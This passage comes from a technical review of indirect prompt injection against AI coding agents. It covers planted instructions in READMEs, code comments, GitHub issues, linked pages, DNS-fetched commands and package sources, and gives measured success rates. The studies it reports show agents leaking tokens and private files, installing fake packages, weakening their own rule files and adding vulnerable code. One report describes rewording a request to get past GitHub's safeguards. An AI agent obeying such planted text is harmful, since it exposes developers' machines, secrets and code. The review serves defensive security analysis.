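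The SQL injection result matters most to developers because a vulnerable database function stays in the code after the session ends, while a saved list of files does little harm by itself. GPT-5.4 never followed the README's instruction to delete the account file or redefine a command, so an attacker can't get just any action carried out by writing it in a README.

### What else could explain the difference

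The comparison holds the payload fixed, but a README differs from a data file in more than its type.

One problem is that every combined task began with the user asking the agent to list the files and skim the relevant ones, "including any setup, requirements, or documentation you come across". This request makes delivery more likely, and it could also raise compliance, because the user has told the agent that documentation is worth consulting and has said nothing similar about data files. The request is also close to the first payload's instruction. An agent that reads the README while listing the project's files could easily treat an instruction to save the list as part of the same step. This overlap would explain the file-list result better than the SQL injection result, because the user never asked for a database function.

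In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the user's request can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. They hid data-stealing code in 20 real repositories and varied what the user asked for. Across 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 45.5% of the time when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but only 8.6% of the time when the user asked it to fix a bug. In both cases, the malicious code was in a test file or called from one. Part of the difference arises because an agent asked to run the tests is more likely to execute that file.

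Zhu and colleagues also looked separately at runs in which the agent had read the planted file. When the user asked for tests, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of these runs and the agent raised an alert in 11.3%. When the user asked for the project to be set up, the attack succeeded in 26.4% and the agent raised an alert in 35.7%. They conclude that agents inspect setup files but treat test files as something to run. However, the planted code was in a different kind of file for each task, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. The study does show that a harmless choice by the user can greatly affect an attack's success, but it can't show how much the request to skim documentation raised Guo and colleagues' README rates, because the planted material was a program, not a written instruction.

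GPT-5.4 might also have ignored instructions in the subtask folders because they were out of place there, whatever type of file they were in. The README and the TODO list sat above all the subtask folders, where a reader would expect them to apply to the whole project. The prompt told the agent that each subtask was self-contained and kept its files in its own folder. An instruction in the maze folder to list every file in the project goes beyond that folder's purpose, and a database function has no obvious place in a COBOL program or a table of temperatures.

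Some evidence from outside the experiment supports this. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study by Day and colleagues found that the layout of a workspace strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. But Guo and colleagues found that injections in documentation still succeeded more often in projects made from a single original task, which had no unrelated subtasks for an instruction to end up in.

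The categories are also imprecise. "Data files" included tables, a deployment configuration, the text of a sample application form and a Markdown information page for a website, which most people would call documentation. Guo and colleagues report only a combined rate for the group, which could hide a high rate for prose and a low one for tables. Because the combined projects didn't exist before the experiment, the researchers presumably wrote the top-level README and TODO list themselves. A payload may stand out more in a short new file than in a long existing one, although length had at most a weak effect among the 15 files that came with the original tasks.

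Three tests would separate these explanations: moving the README into a subtask folder, putting a data file at the top level, and dropping the request to skim the documentation. Without them, the experiment shows that placement changes compliance, but not that file type is the reason.

Code and data files are sometimes a better channel than documentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely opened the README and TODO files but opened code and data files in 77% to 88% of its runs, so a payload in the code or data files would reach it at least 15 times as often as one in the README or TODO files.

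### READMEs as installation instructions

A README has much more authority when the user asks the agent to install the software, because the user is then asking it to read the README and follow its instructions. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation.

Kao and colleagues collected 500 README files from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, divided evenly among Python, Java, JavaScript, C and C++. An annotator added an instruction to the setup or requirements section of each, and two others checked that it looked plausible there. The instruction's main purpose was to send a private file from the user's machine to an outside server, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the machine. For each condition, they drew a random sample of 200 READMEs three times and averaged the results.

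The target was Claude Sonnet 3.7 running in Anthropic's computer-use agent, which can operate a desktop and a terminal. The attack succeeded up to 85% of the time. The success rate varied little with the project's programming language, the payload's position in the README, or how much of the README the payload took up.

Phrasing did matter. Direct commands worked best, suggestions worked worst, and appeals to company policy or a team's needs fell in between. The agent refused suggestions more often and, judging by its logs, tended to skip them as optional. A README full of required steps may therefore work better for an attacker than one that offers advice. Liu and colleagues found something similar for rule files, where marking a step as compulsory made it far more effective.

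The attack's success also depended on the action requested. In a small test with seven trials per action, the agent copied the private file to a server with a terminal command six times, uploaded it through an application six times, and emailed it only once. All three actions expose the same data, so the agent apparently treated email as risky without recognizing the same risk in a file transfer. Kao and colleagues also put payloads in pages linked from the README, which the section on links covers.

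Their 85% is five times the 17% that Guo and colleagues found for README instructions to copy the account file, but the studies differed in several ways, any of which could explain the gap. They used different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from early 2025 and GPT-5.4 from 2026. Kao and colleagues wrote their payloads to fit an installation guide, and their agent's task was to follow that guide. In Guo and colleagues' tasks, the README was background reading, and copying the account file was unrelated to the user's request.

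A simulated version of the test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Gemini model and a smaller OpenAI model. In between 46% and 79% of runs, the model called a function that would have leaked data. These models are also old, and the figures measure only compliance because no data was sent. Kao and colleagues also tried three other agents. One of them, OpenDevin, located the right file and issued the correct command to send it, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The agent complied but the execution failed, so the same model would have leaked the file on a machine without that restriction.

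Human readers didn't catch these payloads, even though they were visible. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people at a European university three READMEs each and asked them to suggest ways to make the text clearer. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader reported nothing unusual. In 18, the reader commented only on grammar or awkward wording. In the other three, the reader expressed vague unease. Nobody identified the planted instruction as suspicious. The reviewers weren't looking for an attack, and someone checking a pull request for security problems would probably do better. But people often review documentation as these readers did, reading for clarity and assuming the content is harmless.

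The study also tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models as automatic detectors, and neither group caught the payloads reliably without flagging too many harmless READMEs. A filter can't simply reject a README for telling the reader to run commands, because most installation guides do that.

Instructions to agents appear in real READMEs. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly, 2026) reports hidden text addressed to AI in the READMEs of 107 GitHub repositories, though such text on GitHub also includes projects' messages to their own agents.

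### Comments that give instructions

A comment can influence a model through an instruction or through a false description of the code. For example, it could contain an instruction to build a database query without checking the input, or a false statement that an earlier function has already checked it. Instructions and false descriptions call for different tests and defenses.

In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested comments that give instructions. They asked ten open-weight code models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to complete code containing a comment that requested something insecure. The tasks covered ten kinds of weakness in web applications. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary coding tasks without such comments.

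The comments may not explain all of that difference. The ordinary tasks used different code, so the models might have written some of the weaknesses in the attack tasks without the comment. The cleanest control would be the same code with the comment removed. The gap is so wide that the comments almost certainly account for much of it, but the study doesn't show exactly how much.

Four of the ten models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They produced vulnerable code 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 84.5% for the six instruction-tuned models. So a model can act on a comment without having been trained to follow instructions. In ordinary source code, the code after a comment often does what the comment says, and a model that has learned this pattern will tend to write matching code. Larger models in this set were no safer, although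 all ten were small by current standards.

For a coding agent, the closest measurement is Guo and colleagues' SQL injection goal, which succeeded in only 11% of code-file runs. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than any model Munir and colleagues measured, but the tasks also differed. Munir and colleagues asked for a continuation of the file, so the comment served as a specification for the code the user wanted. In Guo and colleagues' test, the user had asked for something else, and the payload was an extra task. Guo and colleagues' README test differs from Kao and colleagues' installation test in the same way. In both comparisons, the success rate was higher in the study where the user's request led the model to treat the file as a guide to the work, though the studies also differed in other ways.

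Munir and colleagues also give one example with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from July 2026. It refused a direct request to let users set their own administrator permissions. When the same request appeared as a to-do comment in code that it had to complete, the model wrote the vulnerable code. They didn't include this example in their measurements, and it can't establish a rate, but it suggests that a model may refuse a request in conversation and still carry it out in a code-completion task.

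A harness could check the code after the model writes it, but the best single detector that Munir and colleagues tried missed about a third of the vulnerable completions, and conventional code scanners missed considerably more. A permission prompt wouldn't help much either, since the developer asked the agent to write code and the attack is in what that code does.

### Comments that misdescribe the code

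A false description may mislead even a model trained to ignore commands in files, because it contains no command. For example, the model may rely on a false comment that a function has already checked its input. Comments are useful to models because accurate ones explain things that are hard to work out from the code alone.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studied this problem in systems that use language models to find vulnerabilities. The attacker is itself a coding agent, which adds a requested feature, deliberately makes it vulnerable and writes comments to hide the flaw. It then revises the comments in response to the detector's reasoning. The comments don't change how the program behaves, but they misled the detectors, ranging from specialized open-weight models to multi-agent systems. The most effective comments either steered the detector's reasoning or reported invented results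 from other security tools.

Those invented results show that text can't always be sorted cleanly into instructions and descriptions. A comment reporting that a scanner found no problems imitates command output, which the model would normally receive only after running the scanner. The comment contains no instruction, and it doesn't exactly describe the code either.

*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes a similar trick against models that search a collection of code for examples to reuse. The attacker adds a false claim about safety to the comments in a vulnerable example without changing the code. Security-related words in the comments can make the search more likely to return the example when a developer asks for secure code, and the false reassurance can make the model more willing to copy the flaw. Developers who explicitly ask for secure code may therefore be more exposed to this attack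 than those who don't.

Success rates for this kind of comment aren't directly comparable with the rates in Guo and colleagues' table. If a payload tells an agent to copy a file, a script can check whether it did, but a model that misses a vulnerability beneath a false comment might have missed it anyway. The right test compares how often the model misses the same flaw with and without the comment. As a defense, a security reviewer can remove all comments before the model judges the code, because the program runs identically without them. This removes false claims and planted commands, but also genuine explanations. An agent that is editing the code can't do without comments so easily.

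### Code that needs no instruction

An attacker who can change a source file may not need comments. Yang and colleagues built a system that hides malicious code in repositories, in places where an agent is likely to run it during ordinary work. In tests on DeepSeek's coding agent with the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, code that steals data succeeded in 2.9% of cases when they chose a random location and tried one disguise, and in 76.5% when their system chose the location and improved the disguise over several attempts. Placement seems to matter for executable code as well as for written instructions, but the disguise also changed in this comparison, so the effect of placement alone is unclear.

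These attacks depend on the agent failing to notice something, whereas a payload in a README depends on the agent doing what it reads. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, when the user asked for the tests, the agent read the planted file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. Those successes account for 37.1% of all runs, but the overall success rate was 44.7%, so about one success in six came from a run in which the agent executed the malicious code without opening the file. A written instruction can't work that way, because it has to reach the model first.

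## Issues, pull requests and review comments

On a public GitHub project, almost anyone with an account can report a bug, propose a change in a pull request or comment on what others have written. Agents can read this text immediately, before any maintainer has approved it, whereas an outsider who wants to plant an instruction in the README or source code needs a maintainer to accept the change. A maintainer may later delete the text, but an agent may already have acted on it.

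A hostile issue threatens the project that receives it, because that project's own agents read it, whereas a hostile README mostly threatens people who clone the attacker's project. Some teams run agents that automatically label, answer or try to fix each new issue. These agents often have a shell and an access token, a kind of password that lets a program read or change the repository.

A payload in the body of an issue almost always reaches the model, since an agent that has to fix an issue starts by reading it. Compliance is also harder to prevent than with most files. An agent can ignore any instruction it finds in a table of temperatures, but it has to follow some of the requests in an issue to fix the bug. A developer who types "fix this issue" lets a stranger write part of the task, and the model has to work out which of the stranger's requests are relevant to the fix.

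### IssueTrojanBench

In July 2026, Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University published IssueTrojanBench, which tests how often coding agents carry out harmful requests in issues and related material. They started with six ordinary issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests (Vaughan, 2026, *IssueTrojanBench*). They combined these with four harmful requests and six carriers, then varied the layout and language to produce 696 variants. They ran each variant once on each of six agent-model pairs.

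Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalog of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the agents carried out the harmful action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs (66.5%). The 79% in the headline of a second post by Vaughan is the rate for Codex Desktop alone.

The success rate was 72.2% whether the payload was in the issue's body, a comment on the issue, an attached PDF, a linked website or a comment in the source code. Only image alt-text, the written description of a picture, had a lower rate, 16.7%. Hiding the payload from human readers, translating it, capitalizing it or moving it made no difference.

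The result for source code is surprising because code files were a weak channel in Guo and colleagues' tests. The difference may be that IssueTrojanBench presented the harmful action as part of what the user wanted, which those tests did not do. For example, it presented a fake package as something the agent had to install first. If this explanation is right, an agent asked to fix an issue treats everything the issue leads it to read as authoritative, and the type of file matters much less.

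The results are also so uniform that they would hide small differences between carriers. The table gives the success rate for each pairing.

| Model | Codex Desktop | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% | 84.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 73.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 41.1% | 41.1% |

(Vaughan's table leaves out Cursor with GPT-5.4, but the published averages work out only if its rate was 73.6%. His second post lists Claude Code with GPT-5.4 in place of Cursor with Sonnet 4.6, which doesn't fit those averages. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) confirms the 41.1% for Cursor with Sonnet 4.6.)

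Each pairing had 696 runs, so one more success would raise its rate by 0.14 percentage points. Since the rates agree to a tenth of a point, each model must have had exactly the same number of successes in both harnesses. Independent runs would normally differ by a point or two. The outcome must have depended almost entirely on the model, the harmful request and perhaps the seed issue, while the other variations produced near copies of the same test. The 4,176 runs therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, and a different set of six issues could give a noticeably different average.

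#### Why alt-text failed

The accounts of the study disagree about why alt-text had a low rate. Vaughan's second post says that image-processing software removes the text before the model receives it, which would be a failure of delivery. His first post and Hyrax report that the model received the text but treated it as an untrusted source, which would be a failure of compliance.

The breakdown of failures favors the second explanation. The researchers attributed 82.9% of the 1,400 failed attacks to the model's refusal and the other 17.1% to distrust of the source, so they attributed none to payloads that never reached the model. However, Hyrax mentions this distrust only in Sonnet 4.6, which made up a third of the runs. Even if Sonnet rejected every alt-text payload, the GPT models must also have resisted most of them for the overall success rate to fall to 16.7%.

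#### What the attacker asked for

The requested action made a much larger difference than the carrier.

| Requested action | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Install a fake package | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Weaken the agent's rule files or settings | 84.7% | 69.4% |
| Create a hidden script that runs repeatedly and contacts the attacker | 59.8% | 0% |
| Run a script that starts thousands of threads | 24.9% | 0% |

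(Sonnet's four figures average 38%, slightly below its overall 41.1%, probably because they give all six carriers equal weight. Alt-text seems to have made up only about a tenth of the runs.)

Since Sonnet never created the hidden script, the two GPT models must have created it in about 90% of their runs. By the same calculation, they started the threads in about 37%. Sonnet's lower overall rate therefore comes mostly from refusing these two actions, which look plainly harmful. It still usually installed the fake package, and developers ask agents to install packages every day. A package is also more flexible for an attacker, because its code can do whatever the hidden script would have done.

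The request to weaken rule files lets an attacker move from one channel to another. An outsider can't edit a project's AGENTS.md, but the agent can, and the harness loads the new text at the start of later sessions. In a developer's local copy, the change takes effect without anyone else's approval. It reaches the rest of the team only if a maintainer merges it, so a project can limit the damage by requiring careful review of any change to these files.

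#### What the harness contributed

According to Vaughan, neither Codex Desktop's sandbox nor its approval policy stopped any of the attacks. Hyrax credits the agent programs with the 17.1% of failures that came from distrust of the source, but adds that these failures occurred only because the model had already classified the source as unreliable. In both accounts, the programs provided no independent protection.

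That result applies only to the settings the researchers tested, and a harness may still be able to stop these attacks. Vaughan recommends turning off network access while an agent works on issues, which would make installing a fake package fail even if the model decided to do it. He also suggests denying the agent permission to write to rule files.

The researchers also tried spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text to identify it as data. It didn't prevent the attacks in any configuration they tested. This may be because the markers are meant to stop the agent from obeying the text, but the user has asked the agent to act on that same text.

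Promptfoo warns against treating 66.5% as the risk to a typical project, or reading the results as a ranking of vendors. All the issues came from two repositories, and the researchers used a single task prompt. Vaughan adds that the study came before GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show how OpenAI's newest models behave.

### Vulnerable code as part of the fix

An issue can do damage even if the agent never runs a harmful command, because the agent can fix the bug and add a security flaw in the same patch, and the project's tests will still pass. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the SWEADV benchmark to measure this in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. It contains 750 altered issues made from 150 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real Python bugs with tests that check each fix.

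They made five versions of each issue, one for each type of flaw:

- running a command that the attacker supplies
- loading untrusted data in a way that can execute code
- writing to a file path that the attacker chooses
- using so much computing time that the program stalls
- protecting sensitive values with a weak hash, a scrambling method that attackers can break

Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the original issue so that it still described the real bug but also asked for an extra helper function. The helper's name followed the project's naming style, and the issue presented the request as ordinary maintenance. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's patch contained the flaw, connected it to the working code and passed the tests.

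| Model | Bug fixed | Flaw added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

All three models ran in the same simple harness, mini_swe. The average attack success rate was 51.7%, but the models added the flaw in more than three-quarters of runs. Many of the other attacks failed only because the agent didn't fix the bug. Multiplying the first two columns gives almost exactly the third:

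GPT-5-Mini: 0.635 × 0.817 = 51.9%

MiniMax-M2.5: 0.729 × 0.752 = 54.8%

DeepSeek-R: 0.641 × 0.763 = 48.9%

So adding the flaw did not change how likely the agent was to fix the bug. A model that was better at fixing bugs, but just as likely to add the flaw, would therefore produce more vulnerable patches that pass the tests.

Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool, because Claude Opus 4.5 produced a working but vulnerable patch for 85.4% of the issues they gave it. However, they tested it only on the 206 issues that had already fooled all three other models. The attack success rate for those models on that set was therefore 100%, so Opus's 85.4% can't show that it is more vulnerable than they are. Its fix rate of 98.1% suggests that the selection also favored easy bugs. The result does show that attacks not tailored to a particular model often work on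 a stronger one.

Several features of the benchmark make the attack easier than it would be in practice. Trad and colleagues used the project's real fix to find the function the helper should attach to, whereas an attacker would have to guess it from the code. They also tested each issue on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro and rewrote it until that agent added the flaw. The helpers take their input from environment variables, which are settings on the machine where the program runs. An attacker who can't change those settings would need some other form of access before they could exploit most of these flaws.

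Wording affects the success rate here too. An older set of hostile issues, aimed at the same five kinds of flaw, succeeded in only 18.8% to 26.4% of runs with the same models. The exact size of the gap is not very informative, because the underlying bugs differed and Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct most of the older issues.

#### Whether a reviewer would notice

Trad and colleagues also asked four language models to judge whether an issue was hostile before any agent worked on it. The models were right 44.5% of the time on average, and 62.3% when their instructions listed warning signs. Code scanners also missed most of the finished patches that contained the flaw and passed the tests. Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of them, and Bandit flagged 10% to 13%.

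The judge performed best when given the issue, the patch and the scanner's findings together, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching 75.8% accuracy. In a sample of 600 hostile cases that this combined method missed, the judge accepted the harmful code as part of a normal fix or feature in 359. In another 161, it looked for an open statement of bad intent, which an attacker has no reason to write, and found none.

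This kind of attack is a borderline case of prompt injection. The issue asks for a helper, the user asks the agent to resolve the issue, and the agent adds the helper. A human contractor might do the same. The fault is in the requested code, and even an agent that perfectly separated its user's instructions from a stranger's would have to decide whether the user wanted that code.

### An issue that became the user's prompt

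An agent usually fetches an issue with a tool, so the text enters the context as a tool result. In the attack that Orca Security named RoguePilot and disclosed in February 2026, GitHub's own software put the issue's text in a more trusted position. The Hacker News reported that when a developer opened a workspace from an issue in Codespaces, GitHub's service for ready-made cloud workspaces, the service automatically gave Copilot the issue's description as its prompt.

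The attacker could hide the payload in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't show on the rendered page. The developer only had to open the workspace. The payload then led Copilot to check out a prepared pull request containing a link to an internal file, and Copilot could read the workspace's access token through that link. Copilot then created a data file that referred to an address on the attacker's server, and the editor automatically contacted that address and sent the token with the request. According to SecurityWeek, the token gave read and write access to the repository, and Copilot could create the data file without asking for approval.

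Orca Security describes the result as GitHub injecting a prompt into itself. The change of role probably made the attack easier, since Guo and colleagues' payloads worked far more often in the user's prompt than in project files. But Orca only showed that the attack could work. It didn't measure how often, or compare the same text arriving as a tool result, so it is unknown how much the change of role helped.

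RoguePilot also shows that blocking an agent's own network tools isn't enough to stop data theft, because in this attack the editor sent the data, using a feature that helps developers check the format of their files. GitHub fixed the vulnerability after Orca reported it, but any other product that copies an issue into the user's message would recreate the attack's first step.

### Comments that imitate a maintainer

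*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to mislead an agent even if its developer has told it to follow only the maintainers' advice. The tool that fetches an issue returns the comments as structured text, in which punctuation and labels separate one comment from the next and each author's name from what they wrote. An attacker can write a comment that imitates this structure, so that part of it looks like a separate comment from a maintainer.

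The developer then asks the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, and the model mistakes the attacker's text for that fix. The researchers confirmed the weakness in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three fetched issues through one of two open-source tools from GitHub, so an attacker can look up the format to imitate.

The attack resembles the payloads from Guo and colleagues that imitated a new message from the user. Here, though, the attacker lies about who wrote the text, and the instruction to follow the supposed author comes from the developer. Training a model to ignore commands in tool results might therefore not help. It would be more reliable for the harness to remove outsiders' comments before passing anything to the model. GitHub still records the real author of each comment, and ordinary code can check that field without interpreting the text.

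### Titles and review comments

Attackers can also put instructions in the title of an issue or pull request. Many automated agents receive the title along with the body, and each model received both when Nakibly replayed attacks found on GitHub. A title has little room for instructions, and anyone browsing the project can see it. But it reaches an agent that sorts issues or reviews pull requests even if the agent never opens a file. A filter that removes hidden comments from the body also would not remove a visible instruction from the title.

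Neither IssueTrojanBench nor SWEADV tested titles or review comments separately, so we can't tell from their success rates whether a payload works better in either place than in the body. People attach review comments to particular lines of a pull request. If a developer asks an agent to address all of them, each comment becomes part of the task, as the text of an issue does in SWEADV. On a public project, some of those comments may come from strangers.

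### How permissions set the damage

Following the same injected instruction can be harmless in one project and serious in another. Levi demonstrated this with GitHub Agentic Workflows in *GitLost*, a July 2026 report from Noma Security. The service lets a team describe a task in plain language and have an agent carry it out automatically in response to repository events.

The workflow that Levi attacked started when someone, or an automation, assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had permission to read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Levi posted an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned it, the agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment.

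The attacker needed no access to the organization and no programming skill. GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, but Levi got past them after trying several wordings. He attributes this to a small addition that made the model reframe its answer instead of refusing. That explanation is plausible, but the report gives no count of failed attempts or comparison that would confirm it.

The leak required the agent to read a stranger's text, read private files and write somewhere public. If the workflow had limited the agent to the repository where the issue appeared, the same payload could have exposed only public files. If a person had approved each comment before it was posted, the private text could have stayed private. Neither change depends on the model recognizing the attack. However, the first would prevent the agent from answering questions that draw on several repositories,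 and the second would let it answer them only when someone was available to check.

Permissions help only if the harness enforces them properly. In August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on agents that run in CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that test and release software. In these attacks, public issues and repository files influenced agents with the pipeline's privileges. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists a different weakness in each agent:

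- Gemini CLI executed code before its sandbox had started.
- Claude Code leaked data through a domain that its network rules allowed.
- Codex carried the attacker's instructions over from one pass of a workflow to the next.

The first two cases show the limits of two reasonable defenses, sandboxes and lists of approved domains. A sandbox can't contain code that runs before it starts, and data can still leak through an approved domain if the attacker can retrieve what the agent sends there. The Codex case matters for teams that divide a job into stages. If the first stage reads a stranger's issue and a later stage has more privileges, the division protects the project only if nothing the stranger wrote can pass from the first stage to the later one.

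These findings are evidence that the attacks are possible, but not that criminals have used them widely. Orca and Levi carried out their attacks themselves, and PointGuard AI reports that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed its findings. Nakibly's census of hidden text on GitHub includes 43 real attempted attacks, but it doesn't measure how many agents followed the hidden instructions.

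## Links, package metadata and command output

An agent receives some text only after it takes an action, such as opening a link to a web page or running a test that prints an error. Whoever controls the page or the program that prints the error can put a payload in that text without adding it to the repository, so a maintainer who reviews every file and issue would still miss it.

### What each extra step costs

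To apply the three-factor formula here, it helps to split delivery into steps. For a web page that an issue links to:

P(delivered) = P(reads the issue) × P(opens the link, given that) × P(the payload survives the fetch, given that)

In a hypothetical example, the agent always reads the issue, opens an optional link in 20% of runs, and receives the payload in 90% of those. It complies with half of the payloads it receives, and 80% of the actions it then attempts succeed.

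Optional link: 1.00 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 7.2%

An attacker can put the same payload in the output of a test suite that the user asked the agent to run. The agent runs the tests 98% of the time, and the output always contains the payload.

Test output: 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 39.2%

The model is equally suspicious in both cases. The test output does better because the task already requires the step that delivers it.

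Delivery can also fail after the agent has run the command. *MetaPI* (2026), which converts ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests, describes a setup in which the agent's shell tool keeps only the beginning and end of any result longer than 16,000 characters. A payload in the middle of a long log would not reach the model.

In return for these risks, the attacker keeps control of the text. The owner of a web page can change it at any time, whereas a README stays as it was when the maintainer approved it. A running service can also resend the payload each time the agent retries.

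### Links

In tests on GPT-5.4 by Guo and colleagues, a planted instruction to fetch an attacker's page and follow its instructions never worked from a project file and hardly ever worked from the user's own prompt. Distrust of project files therefore can't be the main reason it failed. The model may have recognized the request as an attack, since it openly asks the model to obey an unknown page. The model may also have sometimes complied, but the fetch failed.

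Linked pages can be effective carriers, however, when the agent has a reason to open them. Vaughan reports that in IssueTrojanBench, payloads on linked websites were in the group of carriers that succeeded 72.2% of the time. Kao and colleagues put payloads in pages linked from a README, where an agent following the installation guide would have reason to look. The README doesn't have to tell the agent to obey the page, because the agent opens it for information the user's task requires and receives the payload as well.

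The gap between almost zero and 72.2% doesn't measure the effect of the link, because the studies used different models, goals and wording. A fair test would use the same page and model and vary only whether the task needed the page.

Some demonstrations of attacks through hostile web pages report no success rates. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* describes how untrusted text, for example from a website, could make the coding agent OpenHands download malware and connect to an attacker's control server. Simon Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists it among several similar demonstrations from August 2025. OpenHands was previously called OpenDevin. In Kao and colleagues' tests, OpenDevin's sandbox stopped the data theft, so this attack may also depend on the network settings.

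### The 0DIN demonstration

In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, described an attack that combines setup instructions, an error message and remote content. They work at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI. The developer in their scenario asks Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running. In outline:

1. The setup notes tell the reader to install the requirements and then initialize the project.
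2. The agent installs the requirements and tries the program, which stops with an error that gives the initialization command.
3. The agent runs that command, which starts a script in the repository.
4. The script fetches text from a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of domain names, and runs it as a command.
5. The command gives the attacker a shell on the developer's machine.

The terminal shows only two routine status lines. The attacker can change what happens in step 4 by editing the DNS record, with no new commit for anyone to review. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate and don't say which model they used, so this is evidence only that the attack can work.

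Only part of this chain is indirect prompt injection, though 0DIN, Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* and The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* all use that term for the attack. The setup notes and the error message enter the model's context and lead it to run the initialization command. The fetched text, which does the damage, goes straight from the DNS record to the shell, so the model never receives it and can't obey or ignore it. In the formula, running the initialization command counts as compliance, and everything after that counts as execution.

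A developer who ran the same commands by hand or through an automated installer with no model in it would also have lost control of the machine. The demonstration is therefore better described as an agent trusting an unsafe setup procedure. In that respect it resembles the Datadog Security Labs cases in which a project's code ran before the first prompt. It's unclear how much the error message added, since the setup notes already told the reader to run the command.

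Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contains no malicious code and that every file passes review, which seems too generous because its script runs whatever a stranger's server returns. A careful reviewer could reject the script without knowing what the server would send, though neither the reviewer nor a scanner could find the final command in the files.

Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results would do little here, because the user asked for the project to be set up and the setup notes explain how. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including any script it starts and anything the script fetches. That would help only if the harness ran exactly the text it had shown. Otherwise the attacker's server could return something harmless for inspection and something malicious when the command runs.

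### Dependencies from the wrong place

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) measured how often agents trust unsafe setup files. They built Python projects whose files pointed to a wrong package, an untrusted source or a vulnerable version. They asked agents to set up each project, install its dependencies and check that it worked. They tested nine combinations of harness and model, using Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor.

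An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything, because a package can run code as soon as the agent installs it. The table adds up the results for all nine combinations.

| What the attacker controlled | Runs in which the agent missed the attack |
|---|---|
| An obviously misspelled package name | 2 of 270 (1%) |
| A plausible variant of a real name | 53 of 270 (20%) |
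| An extra package source on the local machine | 73 of 90 (81%) |
| An extra package source on the internet | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| A line in the dependency list that adds a source | 65 of 90 (72%) |
| A build file that redirects the installer | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| A version with a known vulnerability | 270 of 270 (100%) |
| Install advice in an error message | 0 of 90 (0%) |

Agents were much better at catching bad names than bad sources. Extra package sources are common in legitimate projects, and Bagmar and Saraf found the setting that adds them in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local source when it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected secrets. Most agents never looked inside the package. Detection also depended on the harness. Opus caught this attack in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs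 on the same project in Copilot CLI.

Agents' warnings often came too late. In 68 of the 91 runs in which an agent installed a wrongly named package, the agent noticed the problem only afterwards. Opus in Claude Code named the vulnerability in an outdated package in 28 of 30 runs, each time after installing it. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' poisoned repositories, security rules made Codex raise more alerts but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the malicious code had already run.

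Agents don't always pass on genuine warnings either. npm, the JavaScript package installer, prints a security report after installing packages. In a separate test with 20 vulnerable packages, Opus relayed the warning every time, but GPT-5.5 relayed it once.

Most of these attacks aren't prompt injection in the strict sense, because the user asked for the dependencies and the package installer, not the model, acts on the list. The result for vulnerable versions may reflect a general tendency, since agents also choose old packages when no attacker is involved. In *YUL* (2026), when an agent declared a project's dependencies, at least one was outdated from the start in 29% of runs with Opus and 39% with DeepSeek.

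The models could recognize the vulnerabilities. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known flaws, it refused to install one vulnerable package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. A more general prompt about names and sources had no effect on installs of vulnerable versions. They also built a hook that checks names, sources and versions before installation, and *YUL* reports that it catches 10 of their 11 scenarios. The hook doesn't depend on the model to run the check, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the 0DIN attack, because the project's own script caused the harm.

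### Error messages and test output

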